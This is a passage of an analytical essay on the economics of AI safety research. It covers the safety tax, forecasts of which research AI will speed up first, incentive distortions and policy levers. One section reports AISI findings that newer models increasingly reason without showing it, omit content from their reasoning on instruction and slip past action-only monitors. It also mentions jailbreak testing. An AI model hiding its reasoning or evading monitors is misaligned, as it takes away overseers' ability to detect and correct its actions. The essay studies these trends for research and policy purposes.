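|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100 million | $20 million | 20% |
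| Capabilities research only | $10 million | $20 million | 200% |
| Safety research only | $100 million | $2 million | 2% |
| Both | $10 million | $2 million | 20% |

If AI speeds up only capabilities research, the cost of a safe system falls from $120 million to $30 million. But a developer that skips safety can then do three times as much capabilities research on the same budget as one that pays for it, up from 1.2 times before automation. The temptation to skip safety therefore grows even though the cost of safety research hasn't changed. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that industry insiders already say the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with the push for safety.

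The gap between the two kinds of research is likely to be widest while AI can automate some fields but not others. AI that can do almost any research would let developers choose where to use it. The tax could therefore peak in this middle period and fall later, if nothing disastrous happens first.

A developer also has to decide where the compute for safety research comes from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. If the extra safety compute comes from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates, but customers get less service for a while. If it comes from capabilities research, safety researchers also get more time before each capability arrives, but customers wait longer for better models. Which source is better for customers depends on how much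 they will gain after the period of rapid progress ends.

In Gan's main case, moving compute from customers to safety research early lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. The starting probabilities are assumptions, and the reductions depend on how fast safety research is assumed to produce results, so the comparison between policies is more useful. Taking compute only from customers comes within one percentage point of the best tested policy that also cut capabilities research.

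### Which research AI will speed up first

A forecast from January 2026, *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, concludes that AI will make most areas of capabilities research ten times faster before it does the same for safety research. In one of its scenarios, capabilities research reaches that speed in 2030 and alignment research in 2032. In those two years, capabilities research would make 20 years' worth of progress at the old pace, and alignment research perhaps two or three years' worth.

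The forecaster scored five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research on seven factors, using a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 meant AI could speed up the area most easily. The forecaster combined their own judgements with scores from three AI models, then weighted the factors by importance. Capabilities research averaged 6.45 and safety research 5.21.

The forecaster names clear feedback as the most persuasive reason. Someone trying to make training cheaper can see whether the cost fell, whereas someone working on alignment theory may not know for years whether an idea was right. From the published scores, we can calculate how much each factor contributes to the gap of 1.24 points:

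| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capabilities average | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | +1.18 |
| Limited by labour, not compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.05 |
| Routine engineering, not insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | +0.38 |
| Low risk of sabotage by AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | +0.34 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 | +0.30 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | +0.08 |
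| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | +0.01 |

Clear feedback helps capabilities research only slightly more than a shortage of compute holds it back. Automated researchers help most where researchers are the bottleneck, and safety research needs fewer chips. If the weight on compute were 5.4 instead of 2.5, the two averages would be equal. The forecaster spent about a week on the project and says the weights are uncertain, so the result is less certain than the averages suggest.

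The areas' scores also overlap. Tests for dangerous capabilities scored 5.93, above improved pretraining algorithms (5.37), which need a lot of compute. Alignment theory scored lowest, at 4.04, and the software that turns a model into an agent scored highest, at 7.35.

Results from later in 2026 mostly strengthen the forecast. The TasteVal results suggest that AI can choose experiments that need less compute, which would ease the compute shortage that was expected to hold back capabilities research. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up capabilities research. It would take a similar measurement of safety research to show how far behind it is.

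The evidence on safety research is less encouraging. METR's staff found no use for the AI tests that models designed, even though the forecast rates this kind of work as the easiest area of safety research to speed up. The *TASTE* study also found that models are weak at judging safety proposals. But both results concern ideas and judgement, and AI may already save safety researchers a lot of time running experiments.

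A commenter on the forecast reasonably objected that measuring whether a model has improved becomes slow if models can already finish nearly everything that takes a few hours, because capabilities researchers then need tasks that take weeks or months. Many areas of alignment research could continue with short tasks. METR's finding that research-related capabilities are getting harder to measure supports the objection. But it doesn't apply to making training cheaper, where researchers can hold the model's ability fixed and measure the cost.

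Capabilities research may therefore lose some of its feedback advantage as models improve. It still seems more likely to speed up first, mainly because companies have already built the tools and tasks for automating it.

### Models that show less of their reasoning

Some safety-relevant properties get worse as models become more capable. Many leading models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor, usually another AI system, can read it for signs that an agent is about to do something it shouldn't. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well we can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

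*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) concluded from 25 expert interviews that the foundations of oversight would probably erode unless someone intervened. By December, AISI's tests of new models showed that many of the properties that monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

Models can now solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without any written working. For models tested earlier, the limit was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving certain content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, and in simulated tests they more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

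These tests show what models can do when instructed, and AISI gives no figures for how often they do it in ordinary use. The models still had trouble controlling very long reasoning, so a monitor has a better chance of catching a plan that requires long reasoning. AISI considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that models reason better without written text when pretraining has made them better at predicting text. Some changes to network design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. The study used these two abilities as imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but concluded that models will become harder to monitor through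 their reasoning as developers scale them up.

Only eight months earlier, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had treated models' poor control over their reasoning as reassuring. Safety that depends on a model being bad at something is likely to weaken as models become more capable overall.

In the model of general and specific training, where a capability's level is λG + S, monitorability has a negative λ, so each improvement in general capability (G) reduces it unless the developer does enough specific work (S) to compensate. This can happen even if no developer wants models that are hard to monitor, because better text prediction helps with almost everything customers pay for, and a model that needs fewer written steps is cheaper to run.

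Developers do have some choice, though. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, cites reports that Astra is a "looped" model, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly before it produces text. This design can increase unwritten reasoning beyond what better pretraining does. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report changes in monitorability. People at the company therefore knew about the problem before Astra came out.

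Targeted work can also restore some of the monitorability that general progress removes. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning carries information about its answer. The method doesn't use a monitor's verdict as the reward, because that could teach the model to fool the monitor. It improved monitorability in three test models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative, and also helped models they hadn't altered this way. A model could still do other reasoning silently, so the method may work less well on a model like Astra. It would also be part of the safety tax, since it would use compute that a developer could have used to improve a product.

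### Safety that sells

Safety work has done better where it helps sell a product, as training on human feedback did. Businesses want agents they can trust with their data, and a developer with a reputation for caution may win customers that a rival can't. Companies also have reason to stop people from misusing the models they release, because misuse can lead to bad publicity and lawsuits.

Safeguards against misuse are a safety-relevant capability that has improved quickly while models have also become more capable. AISI's testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a single technique that defeats a model's safeguards in general. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said in December 2025 that the time needed to find one had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. Every system tested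 still had some weakness, and protection varied between companies.

Defensive security benefits from general progress more directly. A model that gets better at coding also gets better at finding and fixing flaws, so a developer can produce a useful defensive tool without setting out to build one. But the model also gets better at attacking. Organisations with staff to make repairs gain most, while a volunteer who maintains a free program alone may receive more reports than they can handle.

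When safety and general capability rise together, it is hard to tell what safety research has achieved. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability and training compute. A developer could therefore train a larger model, score higher on these benchmarks and present the result as progress on safety without having done any safety research.

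Researchers have since paid more attention to problems that larger models don't automatically solve. In the conference papers, work on monitoring, deception and tests for dangerous capabilities grew from almost nothing. Resistance to jailbreaks improved, but monitorability declined. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that capabilities have advanced faster than several of developers' risk management practices, and that risks now appear earlier, during development. Safeguards that a company adds just before release, when customers begin to pay for them, come too late for those risks.

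## Why the order firms choose can be wrong, and what can change it

Economists would say firms chose the wrong order if moving the same researchers and chips to other work would leave people better off, counting those who never buy from a developer. This can happen even when every company makes sensible decisions for itself. Safeguards that arrive late don't prove that developers chose badly, since some may be hard to invent.

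### Harm to outsiders and unequal mark-ups

In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu compares the mix of technologies that a market produces with the mix that a planner would choose, if the planner could move scientists but not change prices. For two technologies, with both ratios measured as N₂/N₁, he finds that

best ratio / market ratio = [ (1 − τ₂)/(1 − τ₁) × μ₁(1 + μ₂) / (μ₂(1 + μ₁)) ]^(σ/(1 − δσ))

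Here τ is the harm a technology does to outsiders, as a share of the value it adds. μ is its mark-up, so a μ of 0.5 means the price is 50% above cost. As before, σ is the elasticity of substitution and δ is the degree of state dependence.

Suppose technology 2 harms outsiders by 13% of the value it adds, technology 1 is harmless, and the mark-ups are equal. The bracket is then 0.87. For car engines, Acemoglu estimates a σ of 2.73 and a δ of 0.19, so the exponent is about 5.7 and the result is about 0.45. The market's ratio of technology 2 to technology 1 is therefore more than twice what it should be. A modest harm causes a large error here because research responds strongly to small differences in profit.

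These are Acemoglu's main estimates, using data in five-year periods:

| Field | What the market favours | Best ratio as a share of the market's | Loss of welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | Automation over tools that make workers more productive | 82% | About 1% |
| Health care | Treatment over prevention | 43% | About 5–6% of health care consumption |
| Energy | Fossil fuels over clean technology | 44% | About 2–3% |

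The health care estimate comes entirely from mark-ups, which are 170% for companies that sell treatments and 46% for those that sell prevention. The energy estimate counts only climate damage within the United States. If it counted damage worldwide, the best ratio would be close to zero. The harm in the automation estimate is the loss to workers, who typically earn 15% less after losing a job. Acemoglu calls all these results suggestive, and the automation figure ranges from 34% to 91% under other reasonable assumptions.

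A hazardous AI capability resembles the fossil fuel engine if customers could do the same job with something safer. An agent that asks before it deletes files could replace one that doesn't, so even a small expected harm might justify moving a lot of research. Safety-relevant capabilities often benefit outsiders, which makes τ negative. If monitoring is worth half as much to outsiders as to the companies that buy it, and there is no state dependence, the best ratio of monitoring to coding ability would be 2.25 times the market's at a σ of 2, but only 1.22 times at a σ of 0.5. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, because companies need monitoring alongside their agents, not as a replacement for them. But even a small shortage of monitoring can do a lot of damage, because nothing else substitutes for it well.

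Mark-ups may also lead developers to focus on recovery from cyberattacks when prevention would do more good. A company whose systems are down will pay a great deal for an AI service that can restore them, but the volunteers who maintain free software can't pay much to prevent an attack. Patents cause a similar problem in medicine because they last for a fixed term, which makes treatments for late-stage cancer more profitable than prevention, which takes longer to test. AI models go out of date within months, so developers have an even stronger reason to prefer work that pays quickly.

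Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* that developers may also invest too little in AI that makes human skills more valuable. They classify technologies by whether they make labour more productive, make capital more productive, automate tasks, let less expert people do expert work, or create new tasks. They think only technologies that create new tasks are unambiguously good for workers. They attribute the underinvestment to poorly aligned incentives, path dependence and a widespread ideology in favour of automation.

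If they are right, developers also build autonomy too early, since an assistant for an electrician keeps a person in charge, unlike an automated electrician. The role of ideology is hard to establish, though, because developers with no preference for automation might still neglect assistants. A program can cheaply score an agent working alone, while testing an assistant requires recruiting people to use it.

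### Racing towards the wrong projects

Firms can choose badly even if they earn the full social value of what they invent. *The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) shows that firms race toward easy but less valuable discoveries, and also pursue difficult inventions when they can keep more of the value. *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) explains why racing gets worse as more firms join.

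In one example, a vaccine is worth 10 and a drug for the same disease is worth 6. Whichever is invented second is worth half as much, because fewer people need it. The total value is 13 if the vaccine is invented first and 11 if the drug is.

Now suppose that the drug can be invented twice as quickly as the vaccine and that delay doesn't reduce the value of either invention. If two firms work on the vaccine and then on the drug, each expects half of 13, or 6.5. A firm that started on the drug instead would expect about 6.2, so both stay with the vaccine. With four firms, each expects 3.25 from starting on the vaccine, but a firm that switched to the drug would expect 3.35. With more rivals, each firm has a smaller chance of making the second invention, so it cares more about winning the first.

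Bryan and colleagues applied the model to the first six months of the Covid-19 pandemic, before governments introduced large vaccine subsidies. They estimate that 74% more firms would have worked on vaccines under the best allocation. Most of this gap would have disappeared if firms had earned the full value of their inventions, but racing alone would still have caused some of it.

*On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) finds that researchers also crowd into the fields with the highest returns. Suppose one problem is worth 2 and another is worth 1. A researcher working alone has a 3/8 chance of solving either problem, and two working on the same problem have a 1/2 chance between them. If both take the more valuable problem, the expected total value is 1. If they split up, it is 1.125. But each expects 0.5 from sharing the more valuable problem and only 0.375 from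 working alone on the other, so neither wants to switch.

In one simple calculation, the best allocation is worth up to about 20% more than the market's. Patents don't close this gap, because they reward whoever solves a problem without giving anyone the exclusive right to work on it. Firms also solve the most valuable problems too soon because, unlike a planner, they may lose a problem to a rival if they wait.

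Coding tasks with automatic tests are quick to work on and lucrative, so both models predict that developers will crowd into them. Within safety work, racing should favour quick partial fixes. A filter that blocks most dangerous requests makes customers less willing to pay for a slower, more thorough fix, such as a method for finding out what a model intends. With the figures above, switching is worthwhile only when there are at least four firms, so this kind of racing may be weaker among a few leading developers than among the many start-ups that build on their models.

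### Lock-in before the harm is known

Some decisions are hard to reverse by the time anyone learns they were mistakes. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, gives the example of nuclear reactors. Heavy-water reactors initially cost less to run than light-water ones and were probably safer, but submarines used light-water reactors. Private companies then invested in that design for power stations, and the alternatives fell behind.

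Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy that can adopt a new technology one sector at a time. The technology improves faster than the old one but may be disastrous, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. Waiting has value because each year without a disaster makes one less likely. In their numerical example, the initial chance of disaster is 20%, and if one is going to happen, it takes 20 years on average. After 20 years without one, the chance has fallen to about 8%.

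With these numbers, and half of adopting sectors unable to switch back, the best plan takes about 40 years to bring the new technology to every sector. If the technology improves faster, the best plan takes almost 60 years, because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. The exact durations mean little for AI, since nobody knows the chance of a disaster or how quickly one would become apparent.

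Private firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order. Suppose a failure at a bank would do 3 units of damage, all to the bank, while a failure at a social media platform would do 1 unit of damage to its owner and 4 to everyone else. The bank should adopt first, since its failure would do less total damage (3 units rather than 5). But each firm considers only its own loss, so the platform adopts first.

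Persuasion fits this example well, because a chatbot that spreads false political claims may do its owner little harm. Autonomy fits only partly, because an agent that deletes a customer's files loses the developer business, but one that breaks into a stranger's system harms someone who never agreed to the risk. Releasing a model's weights is the clearest case of an irreversible decision, since a developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

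Governments can also lose the ability to act. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a government that wants to keep the option of restraining AI must consider systems that could help build dangerous ones, or that someone could modify to become dangerous, as well as those that are dangerous now. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) adds that automated research may speed up AI without speeding up the institutions that have to respond. For example, a law that takes two years to pass would be ready for a capability that takes three years to develop, but not if automation cuts that time to 18 months.

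### Whether planners would choose better

Acemoglu accepts that a government that tries to correct the market may make things worse, and cites research finding that recent Chinese industrial policy failed to raise firms' productivity. Support for broad sectors had better results in South Korea and Finland. He proposes correcting only distortions that officials can measure without guessing which technology will succeed, such as carbon emissions or differences in mark-ups.

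Acemoglu's approach works less well for AI. Officials can roughly estimate the damage from a tonne of carbon, but they have no comparable estimate for a model that is slightly more autonomous or persuasive, so they would have to judge how dangerous the change is as well as how to respond. The approach is more promising in cybersecurity, where losses from attacks are easier to count.

Gans adds that the neglected path may be harmful too. In his model, a technology has two versions, and people learn whether each is harmful mainly by using it. The market puts too many scientists on the leading version. Moving some of them to the other version insures against the leading one proving harmful, but so does improving the leading one until its benefits exceed any harm. For example, if each advance adds 10 in value and the possible harm is 12, a harmful technology is worth keeping after two advances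 but not after one.

This argument depends on the harm staying at 12. In Gans's main model, the harm stays fixed as the technology improves, but in Acemoglu and Lensman's it grows. Growing harm seems the better assumption for hacking, since a model that finds more flaws can also do more damage. Fixed harm may be the better assumption for something like the noise from a data centre. For most hazardous capabilities, then, improving the leading technology is poor insurance.

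### How far money can move research

Clean energy provides the best evidence that policy can change the direction of innovation. Acemoglu summarises a 2016 study by Aghion and colleagues, which found that higher fuel prices led car companies to patent more clean and less dirty technology. In his own analysis of the same data, a 10% rise in fuel prices raises the ratio of clean to dirty patents by roughly 12% to 19% in the long run.

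An earlier study used Sears catalogues to track air conditioners and water heaters from the late 1950s to 1993. When energy prices rose, the models on sale became more efficient, but the overall pace of innovation didn't change significantly. The direction of innovation may therefore be easier to change than its pace. A change in direction can also reverse, as it did when green patents surged while natural gas was expensive, then declined once the American shale boom made gas cheap.

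Because of state dependence, putting a price on harm may not be enough when the harmful technology has a long lead. In a 2012 paper, Acemoglu, Aghion, Bursztyn and Hémous concluded that governments need to redirect research as well as tax carbon. According to *Distorted Innovation*, a carbon tax alone would slow the transition and raise its short-run cost.

In medicine, too, clinical trials of certain vaccines became 2.5 times as likely when American policy changes enlarged the market for them or protected their makers from lawsuits. Patents didn't rise to match, perhaps because the necessary knowledge already existed. Companies also introduced about 4% more new drugs for each 1% increase in the size of the market. Academic researchers responded much less, publishing about 0.11% more papers on a disease when its burden in a country rose by 1%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since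 sick people can't always pay for treatment, but they suggest that companies follow demand more closely than scientists do.

The economist Kyle Myers used data on US National Institutes of Health grants to measure how much money it takes to make scientists change topic. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reports an early version of the study, in which moving a scientist by one standard deviation took four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers describes one standard deviation as a small difference in practice. Moving 1,000 scientists that far would therefore cost $1 billion a year. The published version, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), also found large switching costs, but targeted grants may attract more productive scientists, which could more than make up for those costs.

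AI researchers can probably switch research topics more cheaply than biologists. Someone who moves from training coding agents to monitoring them can use the same chips and much of the same software, whereas a biologist may need a new laboratory. But AI companies pay far more than universities, so funders offering grants have to compete with higher salaries.

The energy evidence applies best where one AI product can replace another, as a clean car replaces a dirty one, and less well to monitoring or interpretability, which customers use alongside a capable model. Car companies can also stop improving petrol engines without making their electric motors worse, whereas an AI developer may not be able to stop improving its models' hacking ability without giving up progress in coding. The timing also differs, because patents responded to fuel prices over years, while a new AI capability can arrive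 in months.

### What each lever changes

The main policies work on different parts of the economic model:

| Lever | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Liability and taxes | How much of the harm to outsiders the developer pays for |
| Purchase commitments | The price and market size for a protective capability |
| Shared data and benchmarks | Research productivity in safety work, η |
| Cheaper compute for safety | The resource cost of safety work |
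| Limits on selected capabilities | The specific training, S, that a developer may do |

Gans finds that liability usually works better than banning a technology in advance. A firm that must pay for any harm has a reason to consider that harm before anyone knows whether it will happen, and the firm can still go ahead if the benefits are large enough. But a company can't pay more than it is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion but the expected payment is only $10 billion. Liability is therefore better suited to ordinary cyberattacks than to catastrophes. It also requires a court to establish whose model caused the damage.

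A tax can apply before any damage occurs, but Acemoglu and Lensman show that a single rate for every sector can't change the order of adoption. It would delay both the bank and the platform, and the platform would still go first. The right tax for each sector is

tax = μλη(δ − γ)/(ρ − g) × quality of the new technology

In Acemoglu and Lensman's notation, μ is the current chance of a disaster, λ the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η the chance that the sector can't switch back. δ is the total damage and γ the firm's own share of it. ρ is the discount rate and g the growth rate of the technology. With their starting values and the slower growth rate, the bank pays no tax and the platform pays 1.43 times its entire output, which amounts to a ban. If officials can't set separate taxes, they suggest a "regulatory sandbox", which changes the order by letting low-damage sectors adopt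 freely and making the others wait.

Purchase commitments can correct racing if they reward the right invention. In the vaccine example, a bonus of 2 for inventing the vaccine first would keep any number of firms working on it. Doubling the reward for both inventions would only attract more firms and worsen the racing. But to set the bonus, officials would have to know a lot about the drug before anyone had invented it. If the drug were three times as quick to invent as the vaccine, rather than twice, the bonus would need to be 8. Bryan and Lemus conclude that patents and prizes may fail because they don't depend on the inventions that firms passed over.

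A government could promise to buy an AI system that repairs flaws in widely used free software, because it can test the repairs. It would be much harder to write a contract for a method that explains why a model gave an answer. Purchase commitments are therefore most useful for defensive security and reliability, which already have some customers. Grants are better for interpretability because the funder doesn't have to define success in advance.

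Shared data and benchmarks make safety research more productive. A collection of recorded agent failures, for instance, would save each research group from producing its own. If the collection doubled η for monitoring, the ratio of monitoring to coding ability would rise by 41% at a σ of 0.5. The benefit would be smaller if researchers aimed at a benchmark that models also pass simply by becoming more capable, as many researchers have.

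Some funders already choose research by the capabilities it would advance. Coefficient Giving designed one call for proposals to favour tools that improve understanding and decisions, and to avoid encouraging agentic or deceptive capabilities. Through *AI Forge* (2026), the US defence research agency DARPA works with the National Science Foundation to support research that companies neglect because it has no immediate commercial use. But the programme's purpose is national security, so it could speed up hazardous capabilities as well as protective ones.

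Cheaper compute can make AI either safer or more dangerous. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who divide compute between safety and performance, where θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Suppose safety and performance each grow with the square root of the compute spent on them, and a developer doubles its compute for both. If θ is 0.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster improve by 19%. If θ is 1.5, they worsen by 16%, so cheaper compute for everyone makes a disaster more likely.

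In the model, a large enough subsidy to one developer can make the world very safe, because nobody else can compete and the winner no longer has to hurry. It would also give one company enormous power, which the model doesn't include as a harm. A small subsidy can reduce safety by narrowing the gap between rivals, and helping a developer that is only slightly more careful than the others often reduces safety too.

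Reserving the compute for safety work avoids some of these problems, but a developer can then move its own chips off safety. Suppose it uses 6 of its 100 chips for safety, and a government lends it 10 more for that purpose. If it moves its original 6 to capabilities research, safety gains only 4 chips. The government could require the developer to keep its own safety spending constant, or give the chips to outside researchers instead.

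### Limiting some capabilities and buying others

*International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, an unfinished proposal from the research organisation Forethought, combines several of these measures. It would give an international AI project a monopoly only on training runs that exceed a compute threshold and aim at certain dangerous capabilities, whereas many plans would give the project control of all frontier development. The main dangerous capability is automating AI research or chip design. Forethought argues that fully automating this work could take AI from easy to control to very hard to control, with little time to respond.

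Forethought describes two ways to enforce this. Companies might need permission for any training run above the threshold. To get it, they would accept oversight and agree not to try to improve AI's ability to automate AI research. Alternatively, the law might prohibit large models that meaningfully improve this ability. Few companies can afford such runs, so inspectors could test a model repeatedly during training or work inside the company. A reader objected that the boundary would be hard to define. Forethought compares the rule to the law against fraud, which works without a complete list of what counts as fraud.

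The proposal also encourages what Forethought calls "artificial wisdom", which includes AI for forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, teaching, and finding agreements that benefit all sides. Governments could pay for these tools through grants, prizes or purchase commitments, or build them themselves. Some of the tools would benefit a country even if its rival had them too, since two countries that can both find a good treaty are more likely to sign one. Countries outside the project would also have less reason to race if they could use most kinds of advanced AI.

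Joint production is a serious objection to the limits. A company could sincerely try to build a better coding agent and end up with one that automates AI research, because both need programming and the ability to work for a long time without help. A rule about what companies try to build would allow that model. Restricting what models can do would prevent this, but it would also restrict many of the coding agents that bring in the most money, which makes Forethought's claim that companies could still make large profits much less convincing.

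The strength of this objection depends on the capability. When Moonshot removed security material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, the model kept most of its improvement in hacking. Filtering biology from pretraining removed much more of the targeted knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also says that filtering may work better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. Limits on engineered pathogens, which Forethought also wants, therefore look more workable than limits on automated AI research. However, *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that a model without obviously threatening capabilities could still speed up research in general, and the results of that research might be threatening.

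Forethought itself worries that outsiders could add a prohibited capability to a permitted model by training it further. This costs little with open-weight models, so the rule might also have to restrict the release of weights. The threshold would also need regular revision, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute.

The objection is weaker against the plan to encourage helpful capabilities. Suppose AI forecasting is 20 points short of a useful standard and general progress adds 5 points a year, so it will be ready in four years. If a government pays for specific training worth 10 points, it will be ready in two. Forecasting then arrives earlier relative to the dangerous capabilities, even if nobody can slow those down, provided the extra training doesn't improve them as well. Forecasting might not fully meet that condition, since a system that predicts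 the results of policies well may also be good at predicting the results of AI experiments.

When developers can't build a protective capability without also creating the matching hazard, they can still control who uses it first. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes giving defenders better access to AI for cybersecurity. A developer might let only approved researchers make certain requests, or offer a tool that exposes a general-purpose model's defensive functions and blocks the rest. This delays criminals' access and gives defenders time to fix their systems, much as Anthropic tried to do with Claude Mythos Preview. But the delay lasts only until someone releases an equally capable model without restrictions, and limiting access doesn't prevent an agent from causing damage during the developer's own tests.
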